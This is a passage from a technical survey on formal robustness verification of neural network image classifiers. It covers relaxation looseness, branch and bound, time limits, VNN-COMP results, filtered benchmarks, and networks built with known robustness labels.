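| 0.3 | 728 | 911 | 916 |
| 0.5 | 232 | 696 | 732 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 381 | 485 |

The single-neuron relaxation failed to verify at least 20% of the robust images at radius 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.7. The network and images were the same at each radius, so the relaxation itself became much less effective as the radius grew.

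The network also lost robustness. The single-neuron count fell by 691 between 0.3 and 0.7, and the totals alone put limits on each cause:

- **Looseness accounts for at least 156.** At 0.7, the relaxation missed at least 381 − 37 = 344 robust images. These were robust at 0.3 too, where it missed at most 916 − 728 = 188. At least 156 images therefore dropped out of the count while remaining robust.
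- **Lost robustness accounts for at least 243.** PGD refuted 515 images at 0.7. At most 272 of them were already unverified at 0.3, so at least 243 went from verified to refuted.

The totals do not determine the cause for the other 292. Results for individual images could settle some of them.

The tighter verifier also narrows the estimate of how many images truly lose their robustness between these radii. The range is 312 to 792 with α,β-CROWN's results and 426 to 535 with the semidefinite results.

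Chiu and Zhang also plotted the average lower bound and the average PGD upper bound on the margin over a wide range of radii, using ten images and all nine wrong classes for each. They argue that any fast relaxation eventually becomes loose as the radius grows, but that this matters only while PGD's upper bound is positive. Once PGD finds a negative margin, the input is not robust at that radius, so no verifier could prove that it is.

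In the two-neuron network, the triangle's looseness therefore matters with Γ = 0.2 but not with Γ = −0.3, where robustness ends first. A plot of averages can hide this difference, because the average margin can be negative while many individual images are still robust, and a verifier needs good bounds for those images.

### Running two verifiers in sequence

When neither verifier is always tighter, researchers can count an input as verified if either one proves it robust. Maleki and colleagues do this with a cascade that runs a fast linear programming (LP) verifier first, then a semidefinite programming verifier on only the remaining inputs. One of their MNIST networks, Grad-NN, has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained with a method based on semidefinite programming. Its results at four ℓ∞ radii are below.

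| Radius | LP | Semidefinite | Cascade | Not refuted by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

(The first section gave an upper limit of 48% for radius 0.25, from the paper's introduction. The paper's table of attack results implies the lower limit of 42%.)

As the perturbation radius grew from 0.10 to 0.15, the share of images the LP verifier could certify fell by 28 points. The share that was actually robust was between 88% and 90% at 0.10 and exactly 84% at 0.15, so it fell by at most 6 points. The verifier's looseness therefore accounts for at least 22 of the 28 points. The sample was probably small, since every percentage is a multiple of two, which suggests 50 images.

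The share that the semidefinite verifier proved fell by 44 points between 0.20 and 0.25, while the true share fell by between 26 and 36. At 0.25, the LP verifier proved 14% and the semidefinite verifier proved 22%. These add up to exactly the cascade's 36%, so the two sets do not overlap. The semidefinite verifier is the tighter method, so it is unlikely to have been too loose for every image that the LP verifier proved. Its solver more likely failed to converge on them, a problem that Maleki and colleagues report.

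Their study also includes a case where a tighter verifier verified no more images. With some of its constraints removed, the semidefinite verifier verified the same share of images as the full version at all four radii. At radius 0.25, both versions verified 22%, although the cascade shows that at least 36% were robust.

The cascade also saves time. At radius 0.10, the semidefinite verifier alone took an average of 329 minutes per image, and the cascade took 191.

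Maleki and colleagues ran the same verifiers on LP-NN, a network of the same size trained with an LP-based method. At radius 0.10, the LP verifier certified 42% of the images on Grad-NN and 82% on LP-NN. (One sentence in the paper gives 88% for LP-NN, but the table lists that as the cascade's result.) LP-NN was no more robust than Grad-NN at this radius, since PGD refuted 12% of the images on LP-NN, leaving at most 88% robust, and at least 88% were robust on Grad-NN. The LP verifier certified 40 points more on LP-NN because LP-NN's training matched the verifier.

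At a perturbation size of 0.25, the LP verifier ranks the networks correctly, because at least 78% of the images are robust on LP-NN and at most 42% are on Grad-NN. These comparisons leave out the semidefinite results for LP-NN because the paper lists the same shares and running times for both networks, which is probably an error.

### When the verifier enlarges the set of attacks

A verifier can also be loose because it considers perturbations that the robustness claim does not allow. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) study this problem for attacks that change only a small patch of an image. They divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, each by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε.

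Choosing the groups makes the problem combinatorial. The researchers compare three larger sets of perturbations that avoid the choice:

- **Full-group** lets the attacker change every group by up to ε.
- **ℓ2-norm** lets the attacker change the whole image by an ℓ2 distance of up to kε.
- **Group-Lasso** lets the attacker change any groups, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most kε.

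The margin's gradient can be used to estimate how much each set adds. Suppose k = 1 and the gradient has the same length d in each of four groups. The real attack can lower the margin by about εd. The Group-Lasso set allows the same drop, because splitting the budget between groups has no advantage when the margin is linear. The ℓ2-norm set allows a drop of about 2εd, and the full-group set allows about 4εd.

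Nakagawa and colleagues tested this on 50 MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and k = 1. Their reference was a mixed-integer semidefinite program that keeps the exact choice of groups. The table shows how far, on average, each larger set raised the attacker's best score above the reference.

| Set of perturbations | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
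| Full-group | 92.82% | 1.07% |
| ℓ2-norm | 20.76% | 0.19% |
| Group-Lasso | 0.34% | 0.00% |

The reference represents exactly which pixels the attacker can change, but it still uses a semidefinite relaxation of the network, so the 0.34% does not include that relaxation's error. The two larger errors fell by a factor of about 100 when the radius ε fell by a factor of 1,000, so they were not proportional to ε. Two radii are too few to show how the errors grow in between.

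The enlarged sets also reduced the number of verified images. On an adversarially trained network for full-size MNIST images at ε = 0.1, the full-group and ℓ2-norm versions each verified 70 of 100 images against one wrong class, while Group-Lasso verified 91. The network and the real attack were the same, so each of the other two versions failed to verify at least 21 robust images.

The researchers also compare the 91% with a mixed-integer verifier's 70%, but that verifier had to rule out changes to the whole image. An image can withstand every patch and still fail against a change spread over all its pixels, so the 21-point difference does not measure looseness.

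The comparison does work in the other direction, because an image that withstands changes to the whole image also withstands patches of the same radius. On a larger, ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.02, the mixed-integer verifier proved 84% of the images robust to whole-image changes, while Group-Lasso proved only 69% robust to patches. At least 15% of the images were therefore robust to patches without Group-Lasso being able to prove it.

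## Can complete verification settle the question, and what do timeouts hide?

Even the tightest relaxations in the previous section left some images undecided. A complete verifier with unlimited time and memory would decide all of them, so any fall in its verified count would come from a real loss of robustness. In practice every run has a time limit, and the verifier runs out of time on some images.

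### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote verification as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

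y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The second and fourth constraints force y to equal z when a = 1, and the first and third force y to equal 0 when a = 0, so together they describe the ReLU function exactly. Stable neurons are already linear, so they don't need this variable. A solver then looks for the lowest margin separately for each wrong class.

If a could be any number between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would reduce to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. So the encoding is the triangle relaxation plus the requirement that every neuron is either on or off. In the two-neuron network with Γ = 0.2 and ε = 1.4, the triangle relaxation's false counterexample has s = −1 and ReLU(s) = 0.2, which corresponds to a = 1/7. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 rules out that point, and the minimum becomes 0.2, the true worst-case margin.

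### Branch and bound

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound, and so do most dedicated verifiers.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the input is verified.
2. If not, run the network at a promising point, such as the one where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin there is negative, the input is refuted.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
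4. Bound each case in the same way. Discard (or "prune") any case with a positive bound, and split the others again.

The input is verified once no cases remain. Fixing a neuron removes its relaxation error, and once every neuron is fixed, a linear program gives the exact answer. The search therefore always ends, but it may have to check all 2ⁿ patterns of the n unstable neurons.

Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, carries out these steps. It bounds each case with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, instead of a linear program. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once this way.

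β stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, which bring the splits into the calculation. Suppose the bound in one case is 0.5 + 2s, with s between −1 and 1, and the split has fixed a neuron with input s as on, which means s ≥ 0. Without that constraint, the lowest value is −1.5. The verifier subtracts βs for some β ≥ 0, which can only lower the value where s ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid for this case. With β = 2, the expression equals 0.5 everywhere, which is the exact minimum of 0.5 + 2s for s ≥ 0.

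The tool also adds cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass the mixed-integer program to a general solver. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe another addition, Clip-and-Verify, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Clip-and-Verify removes the parts of a case that the verifier has already ruled out, then tightens the neuron ranges in what remains. On one set of control problems, this cut the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

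### Why the cost can explode as the radius grows

In the earlier example with 100 neurons, doubling the half-width twice raised the number of unstable neurons from 10 to 20 and then to 40. The number of possible patterns therefore rose from about a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Pruning usually avoids checking most of them, but it works less well when the bounds are loose.

For example, suppose a network has 50 copies of the two-neuron pair, each with its own input sᵢ between −ε and ε, and its margin is 0.2 plus the sum of the 50 differences ReLU(sᵢ + 1) − ReLU(sᵢ). No difference is negative, so the network is robust at every radius. Above ε = 1, the triangle relaxation's lower bound on each difference is too low by (ε − 1)/2. Splitting on ReLU(sᵢ) removes that pair's error, because the relaxation then gives the exact minimum, which is 0 in the "off" case and 1 in the "on"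 case. The table shows how many cases the verifier must bound, counting the whole ball as the first.

| ε | Triangle bound on the whole ball | Cases to bound | Time at 1,000 cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | under a second |
| 1.2 | −4.8 | 16,893 | 17 seconds |
| 1.4 | −9.8 | 933,703 | 16 minutes |
| 2.0 | −24.8 | 524,543,135 | 6 days |

With a limit of 100 seconds, this input would be verified at radius 1.2 and time out at 1.4, although its worst-case margin is 0.2 at both. All 100 neurons are unstable in each of the last three rows, so the extra work in those rows comes entirely from the looser bounds. In most real networks, the number of unstable neurons also grows with the radius.

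Applying the multi-neuron constraint from the previous section to each pair is an alternative to allowing more time. The verifier would then prove the input robust at every radius without any splits.

Branch and bound can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. If we change the 0.2 to −0.1, the input is not robust at ε = 2. A gradient attack never moves any sᵢ that starts above zero, so it can show this only if all 50 start below zero, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ random starts. The verifier finds a counterexample before it splits anything, because the relaxed margin is lowest where every sᵢ is −1, and the real margin there is −0.1.

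### An exact count on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues certified more images than the best earlier methods and found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack on all the robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they considered. Their method handled networks with over 100,000 ReLU neurons, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier.

"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" reports the first exact robust share for an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. It found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and a proof of robustness for the other 95.62%. If another sound verifier proves only 90% of the images robust for the same network and radius, the 5.62-point gap consists entirely of robust images that it failed to verify.

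Explaining a decline, though, takes more than an exact count at one radius. The verifier has to decide nearly every image at two radii, and the larger one is usually harder.

Which cases are too hard to verify also changes over time. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first verified its properties, some runs took days and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. The networks were the same, so the earlier timeouts were due to the tools and computers of the time.

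### Varying the time limit

A direct test for this is to run the verifier with increasing time limits at each radius and count the verified, refuted and unresolved inputs at each limit. If the verified count at the larger radius keeps rising towards the count at the smaller one, the time limit caused much of the original fall. If most of the unresolved inputs are eventually refuted, much of the fall was a real loss of robustness.

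One long run per input is usually enough to work out the counts for every shorter time limit, provided the researcher records when each verdict arrives. This fails if the tool changes its strategy to suit the limit. Each limit should be a multiple of the last, for example 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. When every split doubles the number of cases, ten times as much time allows only about three more levels of splitting.

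In the earlier example with 200 inputs, the verified count fell by 90 between two radii. Of those 90 inputs, 35 were refuted at the larger radius and 55 were undecided, while 15 more were undecided at both radii. Suppose the researcher reruns the 70 undecided inputs at the larger radius with a limit 100 times as long:

| Verdict at smaller radius | Now verified | Now refuted | Still unresolved | Total |
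|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 26 | 5 | 24 | 55 |
| Unresolved | 2 | 1 | 12 | 15 |

After the rerun, the short time limit accounts for 26 of the original fall of 90 verified inputs and real losses account for 40, leaving 24 unresolved. The rerun also narrowed the range for the true loss across all 200 inputs from 35–110 to 40–82.

If the counts then stop changing, even with ten times more time, the remaining 36 inputs are still undecided. The network with 50 pairs is robust at ε = 2, yet its verdict would be "unresolved" after 100 seconds, 1,000 seconds or a full day. An input with a very small, hard-to-find region of counterexamples could produce the same result. We also can't assume that the 36 will split in the same proportion as the 34 that the longer run decided, 28 of which were verified, because the remaining inputs are the hardest ones and may be hard for a different reason.

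*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* measures how much the time limit matters when researchers compare networks at a single radius. The team trained networks with several methods and, for each method, kept those that no other network beat on both ordinary and verified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting α,β-CROWN's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image barely changed the selection. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, keeping the selection similar required a limit of about 250 seconds.

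Longer time limits still raised verified accuracy. The researchers recommend them for final results and warn that short limits may favour smaller networks.

The shorter limit cut the total time for ten CIFAR-10 networks, trained with one of the methods at radius 2/255, from 1,311 to 208 hours. That is a factor of about six, less than the paper's "more than 10x". The 208 hours average 7.5 seconds per image, so at most 7.5% of the images can have used the full 100 seconds. Only those images could have received a different verdict under the longer limit.

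Comparisons became less reliable when the team used CROWN without branch and bound. Among networks trained with the same method, the rank correlation between CROWN's verified accuracy and the complete verifier's was 0.98 at 8/255 (12 networks) but only 0.33 at 2/255 (10 networks).

The fall between two radii may still depend on the time limit. If 2% of images time out at one radius and 15% at the next, the same limit lowers the verified count much more at the second radius than at the first.

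### What the 2026 competition left undecided

The competition gives no points for a timeout, so its scores do not separate robust inputs that a tool failed to verify from non-robust inputs that it failed to refute. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours. The table compares the four leading tools and a simple baseline on the 3,373 cases of the main track.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
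|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the counterexamples were therefore cheap to find, while most of the proofs needed more work. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results for only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.)

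The two CIFAR-10 networks from the first section belong to the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which focuses on timeouts. Its proposer ran the same 1,000-second test on six networks in all, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out.

| Images and radius | Network | Verified | Timed out | Range of true robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
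| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in the other two pairs, as they do in the pair at 2/255, so the verified counts do not rank those networks either. There were far fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, but the proposer trained separate networks for each radius, so this difference does not show that verification gets easier as the ball grows.

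For the competition, the proposer picked ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out.

| Tool | Verified | Refuted | Undecided, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
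| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

Together, the tools verified 27 cases and refuted 12, and no tool decided the other 21. α,β-CROWN had decided 42 of the 60 when the proposer selected them, but it decided only 38 in the competition, where the average limit was six minutes. The networks, images and radii were the same, so the difference comes from the time limit, the hardware and the tool's settings.

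It is hard to tell whether most of the 21 undecided cases are robust. α,β-CROWN found all of its counterexamples within 56 seconds, while one of its proofs took 481 seconds, which might suggest that the remaining cases are mostly robust. But Vibecheck took only four seconds to refute a case that α,β-CROWN never decided. And if the published list follows the order of the four runtime groups, as the recorded times suggest, the tools decided three of the 18 cases that had originally timed out, and refuted all three. SuperSimple's plain PGD attack refuted two of them.

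The explanation for a low verified count can depend on the tool. In a benchmark of traffic-sign networks with 45 cases at five radii, no tool verified any case. PyRAT found one counterexample, so its results alone would leave 44 cases open. Vibecheck found 22 and α,β-CROWN found 36, so at least 80% of the cases are not robust.

### Why filtered benchmarks do not measure robust accuracy

Several benchmarks leave out easy inputs to help tell good tools apart. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN then verified 127 of the 200 cases (63.5%), and SuperSimple verified none. Neither rate estimates the networks' robust accuracy, because the filter had already removed many robust images.

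A benchmark with two vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture behind most language models) excludes images that CROWN-style bounds could easily verify and images that PGD could refute with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. In a benchmark on power grids, the perturbation size was instead adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded.

If a benchmark excludes both images that are easy to attack and images that are easy to verify, the verified share of the remaining images can rise while real robustness falls sharply. This could happen if researchers filter the same 1,000 test images at two perturbation radii and a complete verifier then refutes none of the remaining images, either verifying them or timing out.

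| | Smaller radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because an attack refuted them | 100 | 600 |
| Removed because a fast verifier proved them | 850 | 100 |
| Left in the benchmark | 50 | 300 |
| Verified in the benchmark | 20 (40%) | 210 (70%) |
| Truly robust, of all 1,000 | 870 to 900 | 310 to 400 |

We can't infer anything about the network from the count until the removed images are added back. That is possible only if the proposers report how many images they removed for each reason.

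Removing inputs with known counterexamples also makes false proofs harder to catch. On the vision-transformer benchmark, no tool found a counterexample and α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 cases. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 as verified. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, but it also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The organisers can penalise a false proof only when someone produces a counterexample, and the proposers had removed the images with easily found counterexamples.

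## What do networks with known answers show?

Nobody knows how many of ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers are correct, because the number of those cases that are robust is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building cases whose answers they know before running a verifier.

If an input is known to be robust at radius ε, an unresolved verdict can only be a failure of the verifier. If the worst-case margin m(ε) is also known, subtracting the verifier's bound from it gives the exact over-approximation error. Researchers can also make verification harder while keeping the true answer fixed, which ordinary benchmarks do not allow.

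### Splitting a neuron without changing the network's function

A larger perturbation ball makes more neurons unstable and also lowers the worst-case margin. Li and Nguyen (2025) separate the two effects in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes the same function.

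In their worked example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its input ranges from 3 to 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

The input to a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The output is unchanged. For example, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the original neuron gives 4. In the new version, a is 0, b is 0.5, and c is 0 − 0.5 + 4.5 = 4.

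To see that this always works, let z be the original neuron's input and τ the offset. Neuron a receives z − τ and neuron b receives τ − z, so at most one of them is on, and a − b always equals z − τ. Adding τ gives back z. The general version multiplies z − τ by a positive factor for one neuron and a negative factor for the other, and c then divides the factors out.

The new neurons occupy two layers, while the original neuron occupied one. ReluSplitter therefore adds a forwarding neuron for each neuron it doesn't split, to copy that neuron's output through the extra layer. Splitting ten neurons in a layer still adds only one layer. In a convolutional layer, the same filter is applied at many positions in the image, so the tool looks for the single offset that makes the most positions unstable.

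The example network already had two unstable neurons. The split raises this to four, which increases the number of on-off patterns from 4 to 16. Only 8 of these can occur (apart from ties at exactly zero), because a and b are never on together, but a verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time does not use that fact.

Suppose we add a second neuron to the example. It computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is also always on, and the margin is the first neuron minus the second minus 0.5. The margin is then 0.5 for every input, and the triangle relaxation proves it exactly on the original network. On the split network, the relaxation allows b to be as large as 0.94 when x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, although b is actually zero there. The lower bound drops to −0.44, so the verifier has to divide the problem into subproblems to prove the margin, even though the true margin is still 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives −3.5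 on both networks because it never uses the relation between the two neurons.

A split network is also larger, and size alone could slow a verifier. So Li and Nguyen built a control for each case, with the same extra neurons and the same extra layer but no added instability. The control uses an offset of zero and two positive factors that add up to 1. With factors of 0.3 and 0.7, the new neurons compute 0.3z and 0.7z. Their inputs range from 0.9 to 2.1 and from 2.1 to 4.9, so both stay on, and the third neuron adds their outputs to recover z.

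### What the added instability costs

Li and Nguyen started with 350 cases from four competition benchmarks, all of which the verifiers could decide within one or two minutes. They split neurons only in the first ReLU layer, allowed three times the original time limit for the modified networks, and took the median time of five runs.

Slowdown is the ratio of the new time to the old time, minus 1, so 0 means no change and 11.61 means the verifier took 12.61 times as long. The table shows results for the 41 cases in MNIST_FC, a benchmark of fully connected networks.

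| Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Split, median | Split, maximum | Split cases timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 | 1 |
| Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 | 13 |

α,β-CROWN's median slowdown is only 10%, so a few cases with enormous slowdowns produce its high mean. Many of the others finish so quickly that fixed costs, such as loading software libraries, take up most of the time. The true means are probably higher than the table suggests, because a run that hits the time limit counts as if it had finished then.

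Each of the four tools decided all 41 original cases. After the split, Marabou decided 68% of them and α,β-CROWN 93%, although the networks computed the same functions over the same balls. The controls barely slowed α,β-CROWN and sped Marabou up, so network size does not explain the drop.

The control worked less well elsewhere. On a benchmark of residual networks, α,β-CROWN had a mean slowdown of 6.23 on the split versions and 3.05 on the controls. It also timed out on some controls whose original and split versions it decided quickly. Because running times are this erratic, any single case is weak evidence. On the small ACAS Xu networks, splitting had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN, possibly because these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input ranges instead of branching on neurons.

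Li and Nguyen then reran the 55 split cases from the convolutional and residual benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, with a limit of 20 minutes. Only 7 became solvable. They describe this as ten times the time, which is true relative to the original limit of 120 seconds, but the split cases had already had 360 seconds, so their limit rose by a factor of 3.3.

Even so, 48 cases that had taken less than two minutes to solve in their original form remained unsolved after 20 minutes, although their networks computed the same functions as before.

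ReluSplitter also supplied 120 cases to the 2026 competition, a mixture of original and split networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all of them, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen co-develops, found 84 of the proofs, and PyRAT found 70. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem, found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs, so its verified count missed 71% of the properties that hold. The two perfect scores show that good tools can overcome this kind of instability on many networks, though the mixture included unsplit cases and is not directly comparable with the 2025 experiment.

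### Networks that are robust by design

Troxell and colleagues build networks from scratch, so that a proof of robustness follows from the design. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine constructions.

The two-neuron example used throughout comes from the paired-bias construction. In that construction, the correct class scores a positive constant Γ plus the average of many such two-neuron differences, and every other class scores 0. The differences are never negative, so the margin is at least Γ at every radius.

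The mutually exclusive activation construction uses pairs of neurons that are never both off. Their inputs are

z₁ = γ + t and z₂ = γ − t,

where γ is a positive constant and t is a weighted sum of the changes to the input. The two add up to 2γ, so the larger is always at least γ. The correct class scores the smallest result over all pairs, where each pair contributes the larger of its two outputs. With γ = 0.1 and t between −1 and 1, each neuron's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both are unstable, and intervals allow both outputs to be zero at once. The triangle relaxation rules that out for a single pair, because it keeps the link between z₁ and z₂. But taking the smallest result over several pairs needs further ReLUs, and their relaxation error can easily exceed γ.

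If all pairs share the same γ, the worst-case margin is exactly γ, since every pair gives that value at the original input. A verifier's error on such a network is therefore γ minus its bound.

The constant-on-box construction passes each input number x through

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β),

which equals t whenever x lies between α and β. If an input number can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, setting α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 turns the whole range into one value. The rest of the network can then be as deep and complicated as the researchers like, because it receives the same numbers from every point in the ball.

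The exact-radius construction calculates the critical radius, r*, for a general ReLU network. For each wrong class, a mixed-integer program finds the size of the smallest perturbation at which that class's score reaches the correct class's score, and r* is the smallest of these sizes. The construction then sets ε to a fraction of r*, from one half to at least 0.9999, so the input is robust but may be very close to failing. Because the solver has a finite tolerance, a label at 0.9999 of r* is less certain than one that follows from algebra.

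Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 cases, with a limit of 600 seconds each, on a server without GPUs. The table shows how many cases each tool verified.

| Construction | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mutually exclusive | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
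| Paired bias | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Other five | 129 | 120 | 115 | 86 | 62 | 50 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

(The paper's breakdown of verdicts gives nnenum 102 proofs in total, not 105.)

Every case has the label "robust", but the verified shares range from 47% to 86%. With ordinary test images, which have no such label, a reader might take the unproved cases as a sign of fragile networks. Some of the proofs are missing because the tools did not support certain networks, not because their bounds were loose. Marabou could not process 57 of the networks, and nnenum could not process 77. α,β-CROWN processed all of them and still left 32 unresolved.

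Depth was not the main difficulty. One of the five constant-on-box networks continues for 50 layers after the collapse, yet four tools verified all five in an average of six seconds or less. Every tool also verified all 50 networks built so that each layer shrinks perturbations by a fixed factor.

### The verified count near a known boundary

One of the remaining constructions comes close to the experiment this subject most needs, in which the true answer stays the same while only the radius changes. It uses polynomial networks instead of ReLU networks. The researchers find a point where the margin is exactly zero, place the input 0.02 away from it, and set ε slightly below 0.02.

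The results below are for α,β-CROWN on networks with 100 inputs and polynomials of degree 10, with five cases per radius and a 300-second time limit.

| Radius ε | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0150 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0190 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.0199 | 1 | 4 |

The verified share fell from 100% to 20%, even though every case was still labeled robust. Successful proofs took about seven or eight seconds on average at each radius, and the other runs did not finish.

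The labels for the 22 polynomial cases among the 225 are less certain than those in the other constructions. The zero point shows that the critical radius is at most 0.02, but another part of the decision boundary could lie closer. To check for this, the researchers ran 50 numerical searches per case for a point in the ball where the margin is zero, and discarded the case if any search came close. Failed searches don't prove that no such point exists, so the label "robust" is very likely correct but not certain.

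Researchers could run a cleaner version of this test on a paired-bias network, which is robust at every radius. The true robustness curve would stay at 100%, so any drop in the verified count would come from the verifier. On an exact-radius network, they could divide the largest ε a tool can verify by the true radius, r*, to find the fraction of that radius the tool can verify.

### The Difficulty Profile

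To help explain why a verifier failed, Troxell and colleagues describe each case by five numbers, which they call its Difficulty Profile. To compute them, they sample a set S of N points in the ball, some of them deliberately near its edge. As before, μ is the margin, and its gradient ∇μ is the list of slopes. L_IBP is the lower bound from interval bound propagation, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

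| Component | Formula | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin, M̂ | smallest μ(x′) over the points in S | more room before failure |
| Interval gap, G | (M̂ − L_IBP) / (abs(M̂) + η) | loose interval bounds |
| Unstable fraction, U | unstable neurons / all neurons | more cases to split |
| Local complexity, A | log of the number of distinct rounded gradients in S | a margin with many linear pieces |
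| Effective dimension, d | average over S of ‖∇μ‖₁² / (‖∇μ‖₂² + η) | sensitivity spread over many inputs |

To get the fourth number, the researchers divide each gradient by the largest slope in the ball and round its entries to a grid, so nearly equal gradients count as one. Smooth activations do not switch on and off, so a neuron that uses one counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set threshold.

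With four inputs, a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) has an effective dimension of 1² / 1 = 1, and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) has an effective dimension of 4² / 4 = 4. A verifier that splits input ranges can handle the first network by splitting one input, but would have to split all four for the second.

On the convolutional benchmark Oval21, at most two tools verified each of seven cases, and all seven had an effective dimension above 1,000. Troxell and colleagues point out that these values are more than twice any in MNIST_FC. However, the effective dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, and an MNIST image has only 784. This guarantees part of the difference and so weakens the comparison.

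The measures also interact. The unstable fraction had little effect on how often the tools timed out when the effective dimension was small. In another construction, the wrong classes' scores are convex functions, so the worst perturbation always lies at a corner of the ball. The sampled gradients there are so uniform that A is zero, yet the tools slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew.

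### What the interval gap can diagnose

The interval gap G comes closest to measuring the over-approximation error. In the two-neuron network with Γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin is 0.7 and the interval bound is 0.2, so G = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7. At ε = 1, the margin is 0.2 and the bound is −0.8, so G = 5. As long as M̂ is positive and η is negligible, intervals verify the input if and only if G is below 1.

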